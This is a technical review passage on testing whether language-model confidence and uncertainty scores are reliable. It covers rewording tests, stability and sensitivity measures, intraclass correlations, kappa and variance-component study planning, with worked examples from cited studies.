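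The scale from 0 to 20 instead raised efficiency, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and it did better than the scale from 0 to 100 for every model tested. Rounding to a coarser scale cannot add information, so if the gain is real, the models must be choosing their values differently. But it may not be real, because Dai and Wang measure efficiency by splitting the converted scores at 0.9 or 0.95, and rounding alone can move answers across the split. AUROC would be a useful check because it does not depend on a threshold.

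Dai and Wang also varied the wording in a small test with GPT-5.2 on general-knowledge questions. In one version they asked the model to act as a calibrated forecaster, and in another they swapped the labels at the ends of the scale. The scale from 0 to 20 kept its advantage of 0.03 in both versions, although swapping the labels slightly lowered efficiency on both scales.

Zong and colleagues found smaller effects with GPT-4o mini, which they tested on scales from 0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100, and 0% to 100%. The Brier score was between 0.34 and 0.36 on all four. They interpret this as robustness, but the correlation with token probability was 0.59 on the scale from 0 to 20 and 0.54 or 0.55 on the others. With more than 14,000 questions, sampling error is unlikely to explain that difference.

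A new scale is therefore better treated as a different instrument until someone shows that it gives the same scores for the same answers. Switching from 0–1 to 0–100 may be harmless for some models, but raising the lower limit to 60 is not. Changing both the scale and the wording in one test also makes it hard to tell which of them caused a change in the scores. Meyer and colleagues' paraphrase has this problem to some extent, because it specified a scale as well as using new words.

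The result also depends on which part of the prompt changes. Xia and colleagues rate robustness on a scale where 1 means no variation. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when they reworded the answering instruction, but 0.913 when they changed the request for confidence. The second set of changes was a harder test because it included new scales and verbal phrases. Still, a study that rewords only the answering instruction may make stated confidence look steadier than it is.

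### Scores that pass by ignoring the question

A perturbation test can provide strong evidence against a score. One pair of equivalent prompts is enough if the score for a fixed answer changes by more than it varies when the same prompt is repeated. Llama's score changed this much on the diabetes task, which is evidence against the score if the notice about squared error is neutral.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the smallest difference between prompts in Yamin and colleagues' study, but its stated probabilities left out some of what it had inferred about the patients. The researchers also asked the model for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. Using that diagnosis along with the stated probability to predict whether the patient had the condition reduced the squared error by about 5 percent on average, compared with using the probability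 alone. The diagnosis would not have helped if the stated probability had already reflected everything relevant that the model had inferred.

A score can also pass because it hardly depends on the question. A model that always states 100 has perfect perturbation invariance, and some real models come fairly close. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68.4 percent of questions, and only 79 percent of those answers were correct. Even if rewording the prompt randomly shuffled Gemini's confidence values among the questions, about 47 percent of the questions (0.684²) would still get 100 both times.

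## Experiments that also change the meaning

A score that never changes passes every rewording test, so researchers also need to change something that should affect it. A score is responsive if it changes when the evidence or the meaning of an answer changes. Responsiveness alone is not enough either, because a random score would change whether or not the meaning did.

Xia and colleagues varied the answers to factual questions and compared the confidence in each. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) varied the evidence in simulated cases with known correct probabilities.

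### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on eleven models, using 1,000 questions from each of four datasets (Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA). They measured robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the reworded prompts that led to the same answer as the default prompt. On PopQA, only 64 percent of prompts on average led to the same answer, so the robustness values for that dataset exclude about a third of the wordings.

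For the other two measures, Xia and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and sampled ten answers to each question. GPT-4o sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning. Stability uses only the largest group, L:

stability = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence in the answers in L)

Sensitivity compares L with the smallest group, S. If D(A, B) is the mean absolute difference between the confidence in an answer from group A and the confidence in an answer from group B, then

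sensitivity = average over questions of |D(L, S) − D(L, L)|

The subtraction accounts for variation in confidence between answers that mean the same thing. Suppose L contains two answers with confidence 0.8 and 0.6, and S contains one answer with confidence 0.3. The standard deviation in L is 0.1, so stability is 0.9. D(L, S) is (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4. D(L, L) includes comparisons of each answer with itself, so it is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.1. Sensitivity is therefore 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3.

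Because the three measures do not use correctness labels, they cannot show whether a score changed in the right direction. For example, on the question of whether a lens that is thicker at its edges is concave or convex, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated a confidence of 0.00 for the right answer, concave, and 1.00 for convex. Stability and sensitivity were both 1.00 for this question, even though the confidences were backwards.

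A method that gave every distinct meaning an arbitrary but permanent score of 0 or 1 would have perfect robustness and stability. Its sensitivity would average 0.5, well above 0.28, the best average Xia and colleagues found for a real method on any dataset, but its AUROC would also be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

### A scorer that knows only the question

Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each to show what calibration and AUROC can miss. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of its answers is correct with probability 1 − d. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence. Its last column follows from the set-up, with questions as the rows and their ten answers as the columns, and is not from the paper.

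| Scorer | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity | ICC across answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Difficulty | 1 − d | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Fixed | Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Undefined |

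The difficulty scorer does not use the answer, yet it is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC is this high because correct answers come mostly from easy questions. If the score is s = 1 − d, its density is 2s among correct answers and 2(1 − s) among wrong ones. The probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one is therefore the integral of 2s(2s − s²) from 0 to 1, which is 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

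The difficulty scorer's confidence varies only between questions, so its ICC across answers is 1. The oracle gives half of all answers a 1, so its total variance is 1/4. Its variance between questions is that of s, or 1/12, so its ICC is 1/3. The random scorer gives out ones and zeros at the same rates, so its ICC is also 1/3. Anyone who used this coefficient to choose a scorer would pick the difficulty scorer, which ignores the answers, and could not tell the oracle from the random scorer.

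This does not count against the ICC itself, because the oracle's ICC would also be 1 if the columns were prompt variants and the answer stayed the same. A high ICC is reassuring when the columns differ only in wording, but when they contain different answers, it can mean that the score does not depend on the model's answer.

When all ten answers agree, there is no second group to compare and the sensitivity formula gives zero. Two elevenths of the simulated questions are like this, so the oracle could reach 1.00 only if Xia and colleagues left them out. If they did the same with the real models, their sensitivity values cover only questions on which a model gave conflicting answers, and exclude any error that a model repeated in all ten answers.

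Real scores can also distinguish between questions better than between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question.

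Zhou and colleagues then tested four scores based on token probabilities with five models, on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. In all 20 combinations, the score was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at separating responses to the same question. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they average a question's score over all its responses, which removes noise, but compare responses within a question one at a time.

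A team that sends hard questions to a larger model could make good use of the difficulty scorer, so it seems too strong to call a score that doesn't depend on the answer uninformative in practice, as Xia and colleagues do. The scorer would be useless, though, for choosing among several answers to one question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which uses confidence to weight votes between answers, makes this point about a perfectly calibrated score that is the same for every answer.

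### Results for the ten methods

The table gives the results of Xia and colleagues' main experiment. Each value is an average over models, and the ranges cover the four datasets.

| Method | What it uses | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The model's true-or-false verdict on its answer | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Sequence likelihood | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.68–0.84 |
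| SAPLMA | Probe on the answer's last token | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.67–0.88 |
| Calib1 | Separate classifier that reads the question and answer | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Stated confidence | The value the model writes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to match accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.68–0.84 |
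| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.01–0.07 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Hidden score | A statistic of the internal activations | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.52–0.61 |
| Attention score | A statistic of how the model weights earlier tokens | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.55–0.61 |
| P(IK) | Probe on the question's last token | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64–0.82 |

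All ten methods are fairly steady, but seven, including stated confidence, have a sensitivity below 0.10 on every dataset. Stated confidence has a robustness of 0.98 or 0.99, which would look excellent in a rewording test, but its values for two different answers were on average only about 0.06 further apart than its values for two equivalent ones.

P(IK) has zero sensitivity by design, because it does not use the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before answering as an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem, and confidence after answering as an estimate of whether the answer it gave is correct. P(IK) is the first kind of estimate, so it should not be expected to change with the answer. Even so, it had the best average rank over Xia and colleagues' six measures, helped by perfect stability, which it was guaranteed to achieve.

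#### How far the scale explains the differences

Some differences between methods come from how much of the scale they use. Platt scaling passes the sequence likelihood through a fixed curve, which preserves the order of the answers and the information about which ones are right, so the AUROC is identical on all four datasets. But the curve also squeezes the scores together, which makes the method look steadier and less sensitive. Average sensitivity falls from 0.182 to 0.039, and the standard deviation among equivalent answers falls from about 0.07 to 0.015. Sensitivity is about 2.6 times that standard deviation in both cases, though rounding makes the second ratio imprecise.

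This problem affects the whole comparison. Across methods and models, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.80, as one would expect if scores with a narrow range do well on stability and badly on sensitivity. An ICC would be less affected because it divides by the total variance, so it does not change when all scores shrink by the same factor.

Noise can also raise sensitivity. The random scorer in the simulation had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as sequence likelihood and SAPLMA, because the scores of a few answers in a small group often differ from the rest by chance. Sequence likelihood scores vary only about a quarter as much among equivalent answers as random scores do. If the effect of noise shrinks in proportion, noise explains about a quarter of sequence likelihood's sensitivity.

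#### When a score should change

It is not obvious that a score should always change with the answer. If a model has narrowed a question down to two equally likely answers, a confidence of 0.5 in each is reasonable, and 0.01 can be reasonable for each of two absurd answers. But incompatible answers can't both be nearly certain. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model stated a confidence of 1.00 for both Riyadh and Tbilisi when asked about a chess tournament. The sensitivity for that question was still a perfect 1.00 because the formula compared the largest group only with the smallest, whose answer had a confidence of 0.00. Comparing the largest group with all the others hardly changes the averages, so such cases do not undermine the main result.

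A fairer test is whether sensitivity is higher when the two compared answers differ in correctness. Xia and colleagues separated questions where only one answer was right from those where both were right or both were wrong. The mean sensitivity of P(True) was 0.347 when correctness differed and 0.231 when it did not. The corresponding values were 0.270 and 0.170 for SAPLMA, and 0.089 and 0.084 for stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore changed almost as much when correctness did not differ as when it did.

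Xia and colleagues suggest that methods respond more when they use information from close to the answer. This fits the contrast between SAPLMA and P(IK), which are both probes, but does not fully explain stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) blocked and swapped parts of models' internal processing, and found that models base their stated confidence on information from the answer's tokens. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a small Qwen model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer, and the model's confidence dropped. The paper concludes that the part of the model that produces stated confidence depends on the answer but is largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct. A low sensitivity value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored its answer.

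#### Who decides which answers are equivalent

The groups depend on GPT-4o's judgment. If it wrongly splits equivalent answers into two groups, sensitivity will usually look too low. Two people and GPT-5.5 checked 200 of the groupings. The people accepted 97.5 and 96.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 accepted 90.5 percent. People who sorted the answers from scratch, instead of reviewing finished groupings, might have disagreed more often. The study covers only short factual answers in English, and eight of its eleven models date from 2024.

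### Changing the evidence

Dixon starts from the probabilities a model assigns to whole phrases. Under one prompt, a model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under an equivalent prompt, the values might be 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but both phrases express the same state, urgency, whose total probability is 0.60 under both prompts. Dixon therefore assigns phrases to states in advance and adds up the probabilities within each state. A calibration step, fitted on separate cases, then converts the totals into an estimate of each state's probability.

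In the main experiment, Dixon used a known probability model to simulate cases with three possible states. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior, which is the probability of each state given the evidence. The uncertainty score can therefore be compared with a true value, which is rarely possible. The posterior reflects what the evidence supports and may differ from the language model's own probability for each state.

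The models were GPT-4.1-mini and one listed in the paper as GPT-4.0-mini, whose date stamp matches GPT-4o mini. Before calibration, the entropy of the models' probabilities was almost uncorrelated with the entropy of the exact posterior (about −0.001). Calibration raised the correlation to 0.742. At least on this task, the spread of the raw token probabilities did not measure how much uncertainty the evidence left.

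#### The Jensen-Shannon margin

Each estimate is a set of three probabilities, so Dixon needs a measure of distance between two sets. The Jensen-Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions, P and Q, to get M = (P + Q)/2. It is then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where the sums run over the states. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed 0.69. For example, a paraphrase that changes the probabilities from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.79, 0.16, 0.05) gives a divergence of about 0.0001. A negation that changes them to (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) gives 0.24.

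Dixon set a margin in advance and counted a reworded prompt as equivalent if the divergence was within that margin. The results do not include the margin's value, which makes the percentages hard to compare with those of other studies. With a wide margin, almost any score would have a high pass rate.

#### Results

The tests of rewording and missing evidence used 24 cases, and the tests with added or contradictory text used 12. Dixon ran each case twice per model.

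| Change to the prompt | Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Share within the margin | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | Share within the margin | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Evidence removed | Increase in error | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Evidence contradicted | Share that moved in the right direction | 95.8% | 100% |

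The estimates clearly depended on the evidence. When Dixon removed evidence, the error increased by a large amount compared with the average error of about 0.04 on 100 other cases with complete prompts. But the increases show only that the estimates moved away from the posterior for the full evidence, not that they moved by the right amount, because removing evidence changes the correct posterior.

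The contradiction test is more informative. Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with the alternative that would change the exact posterior most, then checked whether the model's estimate moved in the same direction. It did in 23 of 24 runs with GPT-4.1-mini and in all 24 with the other model. The average cosine between the change in the estimate and the change in the exact posterior was 0.84 and 0.91 respectively, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The cosine does not measure how far the estimates moved, so they could still have moved much too little or too far.

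Removing the prior, the probability of each state before any evidence, had no clear average effect. By Bayes' rule, an informative prior should matter, so this could be a failure of responsiveness. It could also mean that the priors were nearly even, or that 24 cases were too few to detect an effect.

Repeating the measurements would not have made the estimates much more accurate. Dixon ran the 100 other cases five times each. Differences between the repeats made up less than 2 percent of the squared error for either model, and the rest of the error was the same in every run.

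### Should the order of evidence matter?

The order of the evidence does not matter in Bayes' rule, because the posterior depends on a product of likelihoods, which is the same in any order. Dixon's change moved the evidence as a block from after the definitions of the states to before them, which is milder than shuffling it. Both versions had the same correct answers, so the score should not have changed.

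In ordinary writing, the order of statements often carries information. A patient who developed a rash before taking a drug is in a different situation from one who developed it afterwards. Writers also tend to put what they consider important first. Reordering a medical history or a news report may therefore change its meaning, and a change in the uncertainty score would then be justified.

Order could affect a model even when the meaning stays the same. Language models process text from left to right, so when the evidence comes first, the model processes it before the definitions of the states. That may explain the change in the score, but it does not make the change correct.

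The calibration step may also have contributed. Dixon warns that a calibration fitted to one presentation may not be valid for another, so refitting it on the evidence-first presentation would help show how much of the effect comes from the model.

Another possible cause is rescaling. Dixon proves that the rescaled state probabilities differ by at most 2d/m if the two prompts' phrase probabilities differ by d and the phrases assigned to the states have a total probability of at least m. Both differences are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes. For d = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 when m is 1 and 0.10 when m is 0.2. In the experiment, m was nearly 1, so rescaling is unlikely to have magnified the effect.

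The size of the order effect is uncertain. The two repeats of each case were probably very similar, so the results are closer to 24 independent observations than to 48. With 24 observations, the 95 percent interval for the 70.8 percent pass rate runs from about 51 to 85 percent, and the perfect result for paraphrases is compatible with a true rate as low as 86 percent. The design included only two rewrites that preserved the information, apparently one paraphrase and the change of order, and Dixon alone judged them equivalent. Both models are small and come from OpenAI, so the pass rates may not hold for larger models or models from other developers.

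## Studies that measure scores repeatedly and divide up the variance

Published ICCs for uncertainty scores are hard to find. Researchers who repeat or reword a request for confidence usually summarise the results in other ways. Meyer and colleagues count the answers that cross a threshold, and Xia and colleagues average the standard deviations. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) collected stated confidence in six rounds, which would be enough for an ICC, but reports the mean and standard deviation of the differences between rounds instead.

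The closest evidence comes from studies of other language-model outputs, such as forecasts, ratings and labels. The variance calculation is the same, but the results may not carry over to confidence scores, which often cluster near the top of the scale.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer (CFO) of a given company on a given date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They wrote one prompt for each of 6,075 answers that real CFOs gave in a survey between 2002 and 2025, and ran each prompt three times. The one-way ICC was 0.958 (95 percent interval 0.956 to 0.959), so about 96 percent of the variance in the model's ratings was between prompts rather than between runs of the same prompt. The average of three runs had a reliability of 0.985.

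The ICC is this high partly because the items differ so much. The averaged forecasts had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, which together with the ICC implies repeat noise of about 3.4 points. Within a single quarter, the standard deviation was only 12.3 points, and the same noise would give an ICC of about 0.93. For CFOs answering the survey for the first time, the standard deviation was about 4 points, and the ICC would be roughly 0.6. The noise may differ between these groups, so these two ICCs are only rough estimates. A confidence score with the same noise and a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the value Burleigh measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, would have an ICC of about 0.74.

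The forecasts varied more for returning CFOs because the prompt included their earlier answers. The prompt also included the model's own earlier forecasts for the same person. An error in one of those earlier forecasts could push all three new runs in the same direction, and the ICC would count that shift as a real difference between items.

All the runs came from one period in 2026. Graham and colleagues warn that "gpt-5.4" is only an alias, and that the version behind it can change without notice. For this reason, Lin recommends selecting an exact model version for reliability tests.

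A model can have a high ICC even if it often changes its score between runs. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports a test in which three models each marked 291 exam criteria five times. InternVL3 had an agreement ICC of 0.874 but repeated its mark exactly for only 49.8 percent of the criteria. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but repeated its mark exactly for fewer criteria (36.4 percent against 41.9 percent). The risk ratings described earlier showed the opposite pattern, with 88 percent exact repeats and an ICC of 0.16. The exact-repeat rate counts a small change in a mark the same as a large one, whereas small changes barely lower the ICC.

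ICCs can also vary between scales within one study. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a model rated 18 simulated counselling conversations three times. Its agreement ICC was 0.96 (interval 0.91 to 0.98) on one scale and 0.46 (0.18 to 0.72) on another. Fifteen human experts had single-rater ICCs of 0.20 and 0.03 on the same scales. The human figures measure agreement between different people, while the model's figures measure agreement between runs of one system, so the comparison does not show that the model was the better rater. The experts' near-zero ICC may also mean that the conversations hardly differed on the second scale, which would lower the model's ICC too.

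#### Single runs and averages

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, ran three models four times on recordings and transcripts of 15 call-centre conversations, divided into 552 segments. The models rated each segment on about 200 metrics, including ones for the caller's emotions, engagement and style of thinking. For several metrics, the single-run ICC was between 0.93 and 0.99, and they report values above 0.999 for the average of four runs.

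These two ranges cannot describe the same metrics. For an average of four runs, the Spearman-Brown formula turns single-run values of 0.93 and 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.997, and reaching 0.999 would require a single-run value of at least 0.996. Krzemińska and colleagues also mislabel the coefficient as ICC(3,1), the consistency form, but print the one-way formula. The error matters little here because the one-way form suits repeated runs of an unchanged prompt.

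High values were uncommon, and only 31 of 213 metrics met the study's criteria. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, metrics for detecting when a conversation needs a change of approach had a mean ICC of 0.57 for one run and 0.83 for the average of four runs. A system that adapts during a call would normally have only one run, so the lower figure applies.

Reliability also changed with the model. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mean single-run ICC rose from 0.67 to 0.99 for engagement metrics but fell from 0.98 to 0.85 for personalisation metrics. With the newer model, all 15 metrics of semantic appropriateness had an ICC of 1, while some emotion metrics had ICCs near zero. Perfect repetition across a whole group is surprising at a temperature of 0.3. One possible explanation is caching by the model's provider, which Lin advises researchers to account for. Krzemińska and colleagues turned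 off caching in their own software, but that would not affect the provider's cache. Their tables give no confidence intervals, and 552 segments from 15 conversations contain less independent information than 552 separate conversations would.

Some papers report only the ICC for averaged scores. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, reports ICCs between 0.981 and 0.990 for averaged scores as evidence that random variation in the outputs hardly matters. If each average covered ten runs, an ICC of 0.98 would be compatible with a single-run reliability of 0.83.

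The meaning of an ICC also depends on what the study treats as an item. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, reports an agreement ICC of 0.949 over 20 random seeds, with an interval from 0.938 to 0.963. Its 16 items are combinations of a model and a test configuration, and each score is an accuracy over 30 conversations. The coefficient shows that the benchmark separates those combinations consistently, but it does not measure whether a score separates one question from another.

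### A judge run fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks. Each judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 in 50 separate runs, and chose the better answer of each pair in another 50. For the scores, the agreement ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.90 would require averaging seven runs with GPT-4o-mini and three with GPT-4.1-mini.

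Yagubyan gives no intervals for these coefficients. The approximate formula from Liu, Hong and Tong gives about 0.48 to 0.66 for the first judge and 0.70 to 0.83 for the second, if the 58 answers count as independent items. Even a thousand runs per answer would barely narrow these intervals, because their width now depends mostly on the number of answers.

Across both judges, 55.3 percent of the variance in scores was between questions and 44.7 percent was between repeated scores of the same question. Yagubyan describes this as almost equal amounts of signal and noise. But Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which both answers were good, and the mean scores were 9.3 and 9.4. The standard deviation was about 0.67 points between questions and 0.60 points between repeats. If the standard deviation between questions had been 2 points and the noise had stayed the same, the between-question share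 of the variance (the ICC) would have been 0.92.

For the choice between two answers, Yagubyan calculated how often the majority of a smaller number of runs matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Match with one run | Runs for a 90 percent match | Runs for a 95 percent match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 86.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with few changed choices | Not given | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with many changed choices | Not given | 15 | More than 50 |

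Extra runs help a lot at first, then less and less. The overall figure of 11 is a poor guide to any one question because it averages questions that need hardly any repetition with others that stay close to a tie. It also measures agreement with the judge's own majority answer, which may be wrong.

Not all of the changed choices were random variation between repeated runs, because Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers across runs, and order could affect the choice. At a temperature of zero, the share of runs that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

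Changing the prompt template changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions with two judges). Each majority came from only 20 runs, so the majority choice on close questions could have changed by chance. The second template also asked for step-by-step evaluation.

### Repeats compared with changed designs

When a model produces labels instead of numbers, researchers use kappa in place of the ICC. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

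κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two runs classify 100 tweets, agree on 90 of them, and each label 80 as offensive. Two random sets of labels in those proportions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If each run labeled 50 tweets as offensive, the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80. Like the ICC, kappa depends on the mix of items. Coding the labels in the first example as 1 and 0 and calculating an ICC would also give about 0.69. These examples use Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more runs.

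Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 task designs with the same definitions and basic instructions. The designs varied in whether the model labelled the two categories together (in either order) or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and gave a label alone or with a confidence value. They ran each design three times.

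The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of one design and 0.76 between designs. The comparison between designs used the most common label from three runs, which removes some of the random variation between runs, so the drop probably understates the effect of the design. Llama 3.1 8B was much less reliable than the other models, with mean values of 0.46 between runs and 0.35 between designs.

Reiter and colleagues also divided up the variance in the estimated share of offensive tweets. Repeated runs contributed a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points, the choice of model 3.25 and the task design 5.60, so the design contributed about 240 times as much variance as the repeats. This ratio is so large partly because each estimate averages 3,000 labels. Averaging cancels most of the noise in individual labels but not a shift that affects many of them in the same direction.

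A correction that works for one model may not work for another. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

#### Did confidence identify the unstable labels?

Reiter and colleagues conclude that stated confidence cannot replace a comparison of designs, but their results suggest that low confidence can help identify which labels change. Depending on the model and category, there was a 0.68 to 0.93 probability that a tweet whose label changed had lower mean confidence than one whose label did not. For GPT-5.4, the probability was 0.93 in both categories. A single confidence value may identify changed labels less reliably than the mean.

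Confidence also matched agreement between designs more closely than agreement between runs. The calibration error against another design was 0.050 for offensive language and 0.059 for hate speech, compared with 0.074 and 0.096 against another run. This is probably because runs agreed more often than the stated confidence implied. For example, GPT-4o-mini's mean confidence in its offensive-language labels was 90.4 percent, but its kappa between runs implies agreement on about 98 percent of them.

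These results support using confidence to choose which labels to check, but not to estimate how much another design would change the overall share. The design also affected the confidence values. All seven models were less confident when they saw six tweets at a time, and mean confidence for offensive language fell by 6.6 points. Asking the models for their confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

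The study has 3,000 tweets, six designs that asked for confidence and three runs of each, which is the right structure for an ICC of stated confidence. Reiter and colleagues report calibration instead. An ICC would show whether the 6.6-point fall was about the same for every tweet or changed the tweets' ranking. If it was about the same, consistency would stay high while agreement fell.

### Separate coefficients for separate sources

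A single ICC can hide the source of an instability. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate ICC for each source of instability in automated feature explanations. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for studying a language model's internals, breaks the model's activations into features that ideally each respond to one concept. A second language model describes each feature in words, and a third scores the description by using it to predict where the feature is active.

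The table gives the ICCs for features of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. In simulation, the scoring model predicts the feature's activation at every token. In detection, it sorts passages by whether they activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies marked tokens by whether they fit the description.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
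|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.41) |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.50) |

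The simulation score looked reliable when only the description was paraphrased, but drawing new example texts left almost no agreement about which features scored well. The fuzzing score was unreliable even when only the description's wording changed. As in the perturbation experiments, the average was stable even though reliability was low: the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the ICC for detection scores was only 0.15.

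Some of this variation may be real. A feature that responds to programming terms could rightly score high on computer code and low on encyclopedia articles, so van der Ben and colleagues do not treat every change between text collections as error. But the scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

The same approach would suit semantic entropy. A researcher could calculate separate ICCs for resampling the answers, changing the model that groups them, and rewording the question.

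### Using variance components to plan a study

Variance components show how to spend a limited budget because they share a common scale, whereas separate ICCs each have their own denominator. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends estimating these components in a small pilot and then using them to predict the error of larger designs, as in generalizability theory.

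In one application, three judge models decided whether 141 responses from other models were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the overall result. Disagreements between judges about particular items added 16.7 percent, and differences in how judges reacted to the prompts added 12.4 percent. Prompt wording on its own and repeat noise each contributed less than 0.5 percent. Adding judges was therefore the best use of extra judge calls. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent with nine times as many calls. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5 percent, with 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

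On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 percent. Messing's method therefore added questions first, and added new prompts only after using all 200 available questions. When many calls were allowed, this roughly halved the error compared with using every question under one prompt. Running each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method.

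Messing's plans are meant for estimating an average over items. Someone deciding which answers to check needs a reliable score for each item, which can call for a different plan. With N items, V variants and R runs of each variant, the variance of the overall mean is

item variance/N + variant variance/V + interaction variance/(NV) + repeat noise/(NVR)

The table applies this to the invented variance components from the ICC section (100 for items, 20 for variants, 10 for their interaction and 30 for repeat noise). Every plan uses 600 calls.

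| Plan | Standard error of the mean score | Reliability of one item's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, 1 variant, 1 run | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 100 items, 1 variant, 6 runs | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| 100 items, 6 variants, 1 run | 2.1 | 0.91 |
| 20 items, 30 variants, 1 run | 2.4 | 0.98 |

The third plan gives the most precise mean, and the fourth gives the most reliable score for each item. Adding items never makes an individual item's score more reliable, but it makes the estimate of the item variance more precise.

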